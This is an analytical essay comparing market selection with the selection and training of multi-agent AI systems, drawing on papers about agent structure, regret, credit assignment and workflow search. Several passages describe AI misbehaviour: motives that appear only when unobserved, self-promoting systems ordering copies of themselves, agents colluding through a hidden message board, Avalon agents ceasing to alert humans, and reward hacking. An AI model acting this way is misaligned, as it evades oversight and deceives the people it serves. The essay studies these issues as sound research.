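Nobody can drain this company of money through a cycle of trades, because it never accepts a deal that hurts either department. But if the deals arrive separately, the departments veto both, and the company misses out on £400. This distinction is central to *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, in which one speaker concedes that a system needs to do more than avoid being drained of money to have a utility function. It must also not pass up free money.

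If selection worked only through bankruptcy, this company would stay in business. Only a competitor that accepted both deals would put it under pressure, and the pressure might be slight. If the departments learned to consider deals together, the company would act more like one agent, even if neither department cared about the other.

### Agents and look-up tables

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth also hoped to prove that if a system steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states, it very probably contains a model of the world and a process that searches for good actions. Thomas Kwa had offered a prize for such a result a few months before the post appeared, and at that time nobody had proved it. The LessWrong entry *Agent-Structure Problem*, last edited in March 2026, still describes it as a question.

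It is hard to prove that an AI that acts like a skillful agent must search for good actions, because a machine could act the same way by reading from a giant look-up table. The table would list every situation the AI might meet, with the best action next to each. It would usually be far too large to store, and somebody would probably have to search for good actions to fill it in. A useful theorem would therefore have to take into account the system's size and how it came about.

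*Behavior versus structure* explains that the distinction matters for safety because a system that acts like an agent in some situations may not do so in others, while having the structure of an agent guarantees that it will. Winter makes the same point about firms in his argument about rules. The three workshop owners' prices, for example, matched only until costs changed.

### When good results require a memory

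Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, partly answers the objection that theorems reach only behavior. The proofs begin with bets. An agent must choose between two options, one of which succeeds with probability u and the other with probability 1 − u. Its regret is the proportion by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. If m is the distance between u and one half, and w is the probability that the agent picks the worse option, then

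regret = w × 4m/(1 + 2m)

If the better option succeeds 70 percent of the time, an agent with a regret of 1 percent can pick the worse option only 1.75 percent of the time. If the better option succeeds 51 percent of the time, an agent with the same regret can pick the worse one about a quarter of the time. An agent that performs well must therefore nearly always choose correctly when one option is clearly better, but it can often choose wrongly when the options are close.

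Nayebi then uses many such bets to find out what an agent must know about its environment. Suppose running a loom at high speed snaps the thread 30 percent of the time. Someone asks an AI to bet on whether the thread will snap more than k times in 100 attempts, and then to make the attempts. The AI does best by betting on "more than k" for every k from 0 to 29, and against it from 30 upward. An observer can infer from all these bets that the AI is acting on a probability of about 30 percent. Nayebi's formula takes the number of bets on "more than k", which is 30, subtracts a half and divides by 100, giving 29.5 percent.

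With only one attempt, the AI should bet that the thread won't snap whether the true chance is 5 percent or 45 percent, so it could choose optimally while knowing almost nothing about the loom. In general, the estimate becomes more accurate as the number of attempts grows and the agent's average regret falls. Earlier results by Richens and colleagues required the agent to do well on every goal, but Nayebi's result requires only low average regret and allows agents that choose partly at random.

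These choices show what information the AI's behavior contains, but a look-up table could contain it too. Nayebi goes further with agents that can't see everything they need to know. Suppose an AI bets on whether a loom will snap its thread. Two looms look identical, but one is worn out and snaps the thread 80 percent of the time, while the other is new and snaps it 20 percent of the time. The AI saw earlier which loom was which. If its memory is the same in both cases, it has to bet the same way on both. Its average chance of success is then 50 percent, when it could have been 80, so its regret is 37.5 percent. Any AI with a lower average regret on these two bets must have something in its memory that differs between the two looms.

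This conclusion is about the inside of the system, and it holds however the system came about. Nayebi also shows that tasks that divide into separate blocks favor memories divided in a similar way. Good overall results can therefore require the parts of an AI to collectively store particular information.

In Nayebi's tests, somebody gives the agent a goal, and the agent tries to achieve it. The theorems show what such an agent must know, but not what it would pursue if nobody gave it a goal or whether it plans by searching through possible actions. They also apply only to the tests used to measure regret, so an AI that has learned everything about those two looms may know nothing useful about a third.

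### Many motives, one score

If an AI must know certain things to get good results, it might also have to want certain things. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* proposes a general rule that people should expect an AI to have motivations that lead to behavior which causes those motivations to be selected. The post notes that researchers with very different predictions about AI motives all appeal to this rule.

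Suppose a developer trains an assistant by rewarding it for high customer ratings. At least three motives would produce good ratings.

| What the assistant wants | While customers give ratings | When it learns that ratings have ended |
|---|---|---|
| High ratings | Helps customers | Has no reason to help |
| Satisfied customers | Helps customers | Keeps helping |
| To stay in use for some purpose of its own | Helps customers | Helps only if it expects someone to check |

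As long as the ratings continue, these assistants behave the same way, so training can't select between them. The claim about motives fails here for the same reason it did for firms. The developer could learn more by ending the ratings for some customers and watching how the assistant behaves, provided it doesn't detect that it is being tested.

The model does rule out some motives. An assistant that wanted to insult customers would get poor ratings and be selected against unless it also had a reason to hide that desire. Several very different motives remain likely, and Redwood's rule helps explain why.

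### Could competition leave every owner worse off?

So far a developer has done the selecting. If companies hand their decisions to AI, markets will select among those companies as well. Douglas argues that selective pressures already drive much of civilization, that they conflict with what people want, and that they could come to control AI systems too, with catastrophic results. He says critics often reply that this won't happen because nobody wants it. He thinks this reply has some force, but not much.

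The danger might develop gradually. A board of directors puts an AI in charge of its company and at first meets with it every week. The meetings slow the company down, and its rivals have stopped holding them, so the board stops too. Each board would prefer that all of them kept meeting, but none wants to be the only one that does. Over time, companies that put everything into further production outgrow those that pay their owners or look after their surroundings.

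Critics of this story object that an AI is badly designed if it keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board wants. A faithful AI would explain the problem and use the company's resources for its owners when they asked. On this view, the competition does little harm by itself, and researchers should concentrate on making each AI do what its owner wants.

The strength of selection depends on how much growth a company gives up by serving its owners. Suppose two companies of equal size earn the same return, but one reinvests 99 percent of its earnings while the other reinvests 95 percent and pays out the rest. By the time the first has grown 10,000-fold, the second has grown about 6,900-fold. The first would have to grow by a factor of more than 10⁴⁹ to become a hundred times as large as the second. The first, more patient company eventually wins, as in Blume and Easley's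 model, but far too slowly to matter.

Human control could slow a company's growth much more than these payments do. If weekly meetings reduce growth from 30 percent a year to 20 percent, the company will fall to half the size of an initially equal rival within nine years, and to a hundredth within 58. People who expect an effect this large have good reason to worry about competition even if owners need very little income. Nobody has measured the effect for companies run by AI, so the disagreement is partly about how large it is.

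Faithful AI wouldn't solve every problem of this kind either. Suppose AIs run ten factories, each with a different owner. By polluting a shared river, a factory earns its owner an extra £100 a week but does £30 of damage to each of the ten owners, including its own. An AI that acts only for its own owner will pollute, because she gains £70. If all ten do so, each owner earns £100 but suffers £300 of damage, which leaves her £200 a week worse off even though her AI served her faithfully.

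Owners can escape this trap by agreeing to stop, or a government can forbid the pollution. Some people therefore want more research on how AI systems and the people they act for could bargain and keep agreements. Others argue that honest AI advisers would warn governments of a catastrophe, and that a few powerful states could enforce a limit on risky competition. This second answer seems right if the warning is clear and early. It is weaker if leaders hand decisions to systems they wrongly believe are competent, since those systems might not foresee the danger.

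### Natural selection or domestication?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection, because they vary, new ones inherit features from older ones, and some spread more than others. He argued that competition would push companies and armies to give AI more and more control. He expected the systems that spread most to be selfish ones, which might deceive people or seek power when this helped them spread.

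In *The Selfish Machine*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that AI development is more like domestication. Wolves evolved under pressures nobody chose, but people bred dogs for traits they liked, such as obedience. Developers can likewise plan ahead and keep the systems that behave well. Boudry and Friederich accepted that the danger would be serious if AI systems began to reproduce and compete without human supervision.

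They reply that Hendrycks's three conditions aren't enough to make a system selfish, since a flock of sheep meets them as well as a pack of wolves does. But a breeder can select only for traits she can observe. The shop that wanted fewer complaints got a chatbot that hid the complaints form, because the shop counted complaints without checking how the chatbot reduced them.

The economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes studied a similar problem in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In their model, profit-seeking firms use AI in production, including the production of more AI. A machine that steers production toward making machines like itself can therefore displace a more efficient one. Whether competition can prevent this depends on transparency, meaning what firms can tell about the machines.

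Suppose companies use AI to decide which software to buy, and two purchasing systems each have half the market. One buys whatever is most profitable. The other does the same, except that it also finds reasons to order extra copies of itself, so its numbers grow by 10 percent a year relative to its competitor's. After 25 years it has about 92 percent of the market, even though buyers wouldn't have bought it if they could see what it was doing.

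The extra copies cost money, so companies that use the self-promoting system should grow more slowly. But the system still spreads if they grow 2 percentage points a year more slowly than other companies, because it gains about 10 percent inside them. The company had the same conflict with its division heads who borrowed workers without lending any.

Michael Harré's *From Firms to Computation* (2025) uses the Price equation to describe such conflicts when selection acts on several levels at once. He combines it with Elinor Ostrom's work on the rules communities use to manage shared resources, and suggests that similar rules could keep AI in line with human aims. As with the firms that lent workers, the equation can show which level of selection is stronger, but not why some systems spread.

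In the purchasing example, a company could require a person to approve every new copy. This requirement would slow the system's spread only if that person could judge what a copy was worth without relying on the system's advice.

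## Does selecting on a whole system's score make its AI components act as one optimizer?

Many AI systems consist of several agents, which are language models that can take actions such as running programs or sending messages. Outer selection means choosing or adjusting such a system by its overall score, regardless of what each agent aims at. Developers can do this by searching many arrangements of agents or by training all the agents together.

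### Searching for a good arrangement

Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, used a search program called AFlow to arrange small language models into teams that solve logic puzzles. It builds each arrangement from six kinds of block. In one, agents solve a puzzle separately and another agent combines their answers. In others, they debate or take turns adding to a shared document. A search repeats four steps for 20 rounds:

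1. AFlow picks one of the four best arrangements so far, with some preference for higher scores.
2. A larger model, GPT-5.4, reads the arrangement's code and past scores and proposes a change, such as adding a debate or rewriting an agent's instructions.
3. The new arrangement attempts 20 puzzles, and a program checks the answers.
4. AFlow records the score and the cost.

To study what good arrangements had in common, Cadet and colleagues kept all 28,568 that worked, whereas a search normally keeps only the best one.

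### Training the parts together

Joint training changes the models themselves. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to run a small organization, with one agent as chief executive and up to eight specialists that it could hire. All of them were copies of the same model with different instructions. Each round of training worked like this:

1. An organization gets a task and a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training.
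2. The agents plan, exchange messages and share files until they finish or run out of time.
3. The trainer adds up everything the organization earned.
4. The trainer compares this total with those of other attempts at the same task, usually in groups of 16.
5. If the attempt did better than average, the trainer makes everything that every agent wrote in it more likely. If it did worse, the trainer makes all of it less likely.

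Nobody estimates what each agent contributed. As in the replicator equation, success means beating the current average, so the model learns nothing if all 16 attempts get the same score.

### How search and training differ from a market

| | Market | Search | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Rivals copy routines with errors | Exact copies of a program | Every agent runs the same model |
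| Speed | Often decades | 20 rounds | 200 rounds |
| Objective | Profit, at prices that change as firms grow | A fixed test | Fixed rewards, but changing teammates |
| Variety | Whatever firms try | Whatever the larger model proposes | Differences between attempts |
| Noise | Luck, demand, rents | Few test tasks | Luck, including that of every other agent |
| Credit | Goes to the whole firm | Goes to the whole arrangement | The same for every agent |

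Alchian left open why firms keep their methods. Exact copying removes this problem for AI programs, because a program keeps its instructions until somebody changes them. A developer can also run a thousand copies of the winning program the next day, without waiting for it to gain market share. The copies may still give different answers, because language models choose words partly at random, but selection only requires the rule to last, as in Winter's model.

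In a search, success doesn't change the objective. Solving more puzzles doesn't make the puzzles harder, whereas the price of cloth falls when an efficient mill expands. Joint training is less stable because each agent's teammates change along with the shared model, so a way of passing on information that worked earlier in training may stop working.

Agents also can't easily spread inside one of these systems at the others' expense, unlike the division heads who borrowed workers and never lent any. So these systems have no close counterpart to the losses inside firms that the Price equation measures.

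Variety is more of a problem. AFlow can test only what GPT-5.4 proposes, and it improves arrangements one edit at a time. Like Alchian's grasshopper, it can therefore get stuck, here on an arrangement that no single edit improves even though a better one exists. AFlow sometimes builds on an arrangement other than the best one so far, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Which agent deserves the credit?

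*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) analyzes systems in which several agents answer a question and a program called a router picks one answer. Suppose the router picks agent 1's answer 80 percent of the time and agent 2's answer the rest of the time, and a correct answer earns 1. The table gives average rewards. Agent 1's contribution is the average reward of this system minus that of a system with agent 2 alone.

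| Who is right | Shared reward, paid to each agent | Agent 1's pay if only the chosen agent earns | What agent 1 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |

Rewarding only the chosen agent trains agent 1 to get chosen, whether or not it is useful. When both agents are right, agent 1 adds nothing but still gets 0.8 that would otherwise have gone to agent 2. Markets reward firms in much the same way, since a firm profits from customers it takes from a rival even if they were just as happy with the rival.

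When agents share a reward, an agent gains nothing by displacing another. Ben-Gal and Tong show that a shared reward pushes each agent, on average, in the direction that raises the system's score. This is a good theoretical reason to expect jointly trained agents to work well together, and markets have no equivalent.

But each agent's update also depends on how well the others happened to do. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) points out that under a shared final reward, an agent that contributes little or does harm gets the same signal as its partner. Suppose a specialist could raise its organization's chance of success from 50 to 52 percent by checking the others' work. Training should eventually favor checking, but a trainer who compares 16 attempts at a time will often find that the attempts with checking had a lower success rate than those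 without.

Trainers can reduce this noise by subtracting from the reward an estimate of what the system would have earned without the agent. Ben-Gal and Tong tried this on math word problems. With nine agents, the system learned faster than under a shared reward and tolerated twice the learning rate (the size of each adjustment). With three agents, they could not tell the methods apart.

Assigning credit more finely can take a lot of computation. One method uses the Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. Nine agents can form 512 groups, and 20 can form more than a million. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of such methods, calls this approach intractable for teams of the size industry uses. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes a method that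 takes less computation. It first divides credit between agents by comparing teams with different members, then compares each agent's own attempts.

### Choosing between 71 percent and 68 percent

*AdaptFlow* (2025) states the goal of a search as

W* = argmax E[J(W, T)]

The best arrangement W* is the one with the highest expected score J over all tasks T of a certain kind. A search can only estimate that expected score from the average on the tasks it has tried.

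Suppose one arrangement solves 71 percent of all such tasks and another solves 68 percent, and a developer tests each on its own random sample of 200. The typical chance error in the difference between their scores is

√(0.71 × 0.29/200 + 0.68 × 0.32/200) ≈ 0.046

or 4.6 percentage points. The true difference is only 3 points, so the better arrangement comes out ahead only about 74 percent of the time, if a coin toss settles ties.

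| Tasks in each sample | Chance of ranking the two correctly |
|---|---|
| 20 | 58% |
| 200 | 74% |
| 1,270 | 95% |

Testing both arrangements on the same tasks makes it easier to tell which is better. If they get the same result on 85 percent of tasks, a test on 200 shared tasks ranks them correctly about 86 percent of the time. AFlow reuses the same 20 puzzles throughout a search, which makes comparisons fairer but lets the search adapt to quirks of those puzzles.

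Noise distorts selection more when there are many candidates. Suppose a search tests 20 arrangements, each on its own sample of 200 tasks. If 19 have a true success rate of 68 percent and one has 71 percent, the search picks the best one only about a fifth of the time. If all 20 have a true rate of 68 percent, the winner still scores about 74 percent on average. A developer who reports that score is reporting the winner's luck as well as its ability, like someone who studies only the survivors of Borel's coin-tossing game.

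A search can still detect large differences. Even when each arrangement is tested on only 20 tasks, one that solves 70 percent will rank above one that solves 50 percent about nine times in ten. So a search can remove bad designs quickly but leave many small faults in place.

### How much do scores improve?

Cadet and colleagues compared their teams, built only from smaller models in the same family, with GPT-5.4 working alone. On a puzzle called StackPermutation, GPT-5.4 solved 47 percent and the teams averaged 85 percent. On NaturalLanguageNavigation the figures were 10 and 89 percent, and on MagicSquare 3 and 36 percent. These are some of the largest gains. A team could also call its models up to 20 times while GPT-5.4 had one attempt, so some of the improvement may come from the extra calls rather than from good organization.

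The saved arrangements give a better idea of which designs helped. In searches that Cadet and colleagues had set aside for checking, arrangements with a shared document scored 13.5 points higher on the median puzzle than those without one. Arrangements that started with agents working separately scored 4.5 points lower. Longer instructions went with a gain of 11.8 points, about as much as the choice of arrangement. GPT-5.4 chose all these features, so arrangements with one of them may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

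*AgentSwift* (2025) reports that its search found agents that beat both hand-built ones and those from earlier search methods.

Joint training also raised the Avalon model's average score on 16 tests outside its training, from 46.3 to 51.8 percent over the 200 rounds. That average includes runs in which one agent worked alone, so it doesn't isolate the effect of teamwork. Zarov and colleagues also compared the finished model's organizations with three alternatives, including a single agent that had to write at least as much as the whole organization, and eight agents that worked without communicating, after which the model picked one of their answers.

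| Test | One agent | Organization with up to eight specialists | One agent writing as much | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Research (DRACO) | 50.5% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| Coding (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| Coding (SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |

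The organization beat the single agent on 12 of 16 tests and scored 3.6 points higher on average across all 16. On the tests it won, a single agent made to write more achieved about four-fifths of the same gain. The organization's clearest advantage was speed, taking about a third as long as the single agent that wrote the same amount.

Something in the training taught the model to use an organization. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which started from the same base model but was trained differently, scored 2.7 points lower on average when working as an organization than when working alone. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that the drop may reflect unfamiliarity with the tools rather than an inability to cooperate.

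All these results are about scores. A team can do better because one agent checks another's arithmetic, whatever either of them is aiming at.

### More workers, worse results

In the Avalon results, organizations sometimes scored lower when they could hire more specialists, which bears on whether an organization acts as a single optimizer. On SWE-Bench Pro, organizations solved 35.3 percent of the tasks when they could hire two specialists, but only 23.5 percent when they could hire eight. On the Olympiad proofs, the score fell from 45.2 percent with up to four specialists to 39.0 percent with up to eight.

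A single optimizer allowed to hire eight specialists could still hire two and do at least as well as before. An organization that does worse when allowed to hire more specialists is therefore not choosing its size to get the best score. Results on a single test are noisy, but the training makes this one more believable. Organizations were penalized for hiring fewer specialists than they were allowed, so the model may have learned a habit of hiring that it kept even on tasks where it does harm. The workshop owner with the customary markup makes the same kind of mistake when her rent changes.

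Larger teams also spent more of their time coordinating. Messages, plans and reading one another's work took up 12 percent of working time with one specialist and 30 percent with eight. The agents got better at organizing themselves. Chief executives began to hire lead engineers, and organizations reviewed their own work more often, but this had not made large teams worthwhile for coding.

### What happens in situations nobody scored?

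Suppose an insurer tests two systems in which one agent drafts replies to claims and another checks them. In one system, the checker rejects drafts that contradict the customer's policy. In the other, it rejects drafts of more than 200 words, and the wrong drafts in the test happen to be the only long ones. Both systems get the same score. Then a flood brings in claims that need long replies, and the second checker rejects correct drafts.

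*Learning to Compose for Cross-domain Agentic Workflow Generation* (2026) warns that copying successful workflows can fail on different tasks, because it doesn't isolate which features caused the success. Alchian's firms had the same difficulty when they imitated a lucky rival. Developers have often dealt with this by running a new search for each kind of task. *Why Search When You Can Transfer?* (2026) proposes reusing structural knowledge from earlier searches, so that a new task needs almost no extra computation. Developers would have less need for either approach if searches regularly produced general optimizers.

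Training can also change behavior unrelated to anything the trainer scored. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write code with security holes. Afterward, the model also suggested hiring an assassin when a user was having trouble with their spouse.

Zarov and colleagues tested groups of Avalon agents in games not used in their training. In one, each agent divides its money between itself and a pool that benefits everyone. After 100 rounds of training, agents contributed 81 percent on average. After 150 rounds they contributed 31 percent, and by the end about half. When agents could punish one another for keeping too much, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 percent.

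In another game, eight agents choose between hunting a stag, which succeeds only if at least six take part, and catching a hare, which always succeeds. The share choosing the stag fell from 98 to 56 percent during training. The agents mostly wrote in their reasoning that they could not rely on the others.

An agent that wants the group to do well might still choose the hare if it expects the hunt to fail, so the stag hunt is weak evidence of what the agents want. The first game is stronger evidence. In the usual version, every contribution raises the group's total whatever the others do, so agents that cared only about the total would contribute everything without any threat of punishment. These agents were copies of one model and had trained only on shared success, but they still did not carry a shared objective into the new situation.

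The agents may have had a common goal in their ordinary work. During training, the share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10 percent to nearly 60 percent. Perhaps the agents pursue a common goal when a task gives them one and treat a game with separate payoffs as a contest. That would still fall short of pursuing the same objective in new circumstances too.

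Other tests measured whether agents would report problems to people. One drew on an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated through an improvised message board and none alerted a human. In Zarov and colleagues' version, other agents pressed the Avalon agents to join a cyberattack that would win credit for work nobody had done. No Avalon agent joined at any stage of training, but the share of runs in which an agent alerted the people in charge of the test fell from 77 percent after 50 rounds of training to zero by the end.

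Reports also nearly stopped in a test in which agents could take control from a human committee, although no agent did. In a third test, about a doctored safety report, the share of agents that told the regulator fell from 68 percent to below 40, rose back to 68, and ended at 53.

Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting to outsiders declined because training had never rewarded it. They did not train a comparable model as a single agent, so we can't tell whether the shared reward caused the decline or any long training on task scores would have. Either way, the refusals count against the idea that these agents pursue only their score.

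### Gwern's argument about inner and outer goals

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern explains why a system selected for one thing may consist of parts that pursue others. If a company's only feedback were whether it went bankrupt, its staff would make millions of decisions over many years and then learn a single fact, which wouldn't show which decisions were good. The company would therefore learn extremely slowly.

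Companies therefore use faster signals, such as the number of daily users, and they motivate employees through pay, company culture and the respect of colleagues. These signals can be misleading, since a company may gain users while losing money on each of them. But if they mislead the company too badly, it eventually goes bankrupt. In Gwern's terms, a slow outer process that measures what matters constrains a fast inner process that measures something else.

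Gwern's clearest example from AI is a population of 30 agents that DeepMind trained to play a team game of capture the flag. During a match, each agent learned from points for events such as taking a flag. Between matches, the trainers replaced losing agents with copies of winning ones, altering, among other things, how much the copies valued each kind of event. An agent could therefore learn quickly from its own rewards without aiming to win, but which rewards survived depended on which agents won.

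Gwern expects selection to have a stronger effect on programs than on firms, because an excellent company can't clone itself. Its new branch may lack whatever made the original succeed, so the best firms don't take over one industry after another.

An outer process can discipline an inner one only if the inner process can't tamper with the outer signal. Gwern illustrates this with patients who had lost the ability to feel pain. Researchers gave them devices that shocked them when they were about to injure themselves. Some patients switched the device off, did the harmful thing and switched it back on.

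Test scores are easier to cheat than bankruptcy, which is hard to switch off. Zarov and colleagues found problems in nearly all the public training tasks they used, including ways to earn the reward without doing the work. Bankruptcy is also an imperfect signal, since the aggressive brewery could drive a rival out of business even if the rival had wasted nothing. Gwern also grants that bankruptcy is slow. A large corporation can take decades to fail, and its parts can pursue almost anything in the meantime.

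### One optimizer, or parts that fit together?

The argument for expecting the components to act as one optimizer is that AI systems can be shaped in ways that markets can't. A trainer can reward every part for the success of the whole, copy the result exactly and repeat the process hundreds of times. A single authority can also move resources between the parts, as the owner of the merged potteries could. If all the agents are copies of one model, they all share any aim that training gives it. As tasks become longer and more varied, selection should increasingly favor systems that plan.

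Hadfield and Koh add that developers build AI agents to optimize, which is also how economists model people. They cite experiments in which language models chose as if they were maximizing expected utility. But they also cite doubts about whether the models' preferences are stable, and tests in which most models did barely better than guessing at profit-maximization problems. Those tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about what current models can do. Hadfield and Koh's other objection applies however capable the models are. A reward, like an employment contract, can't cover every situation, so even if an agent is an optimizer, nobody can be sure what it is optimizing.

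Better training might remove some of the failures described here. A trainer could stop penalizing small teams, reward reports to outsiders and add games with a common pool to the training tasks, and each change would probably improve the behavior it targets. But the improvement would come from scoring one more situation, as when the shop tested new chatbots after opening a telephone line. To find out whether the agents had acquired one objective, the trainer would have to leave some situations out of training and see whether all the agents adjusted to them as that objective requires.

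Agents can look like one optimizer when nobody has selected on their joint score. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which separate pricing programs, each learning for itself, settled on prices above the competitive level. Suppose two such programs ran the two breweries and both ended up charging £75 a barrel, the price a single owner would charge. Someone who saw only the price might conclude that a single optimizer had set it. One explanation is that the programs explored too few alternatives, and that forcing them to experiment pushes prices back toward the competitive level. A single owner who experimented with lower prices would see profits fall and go back to £75.
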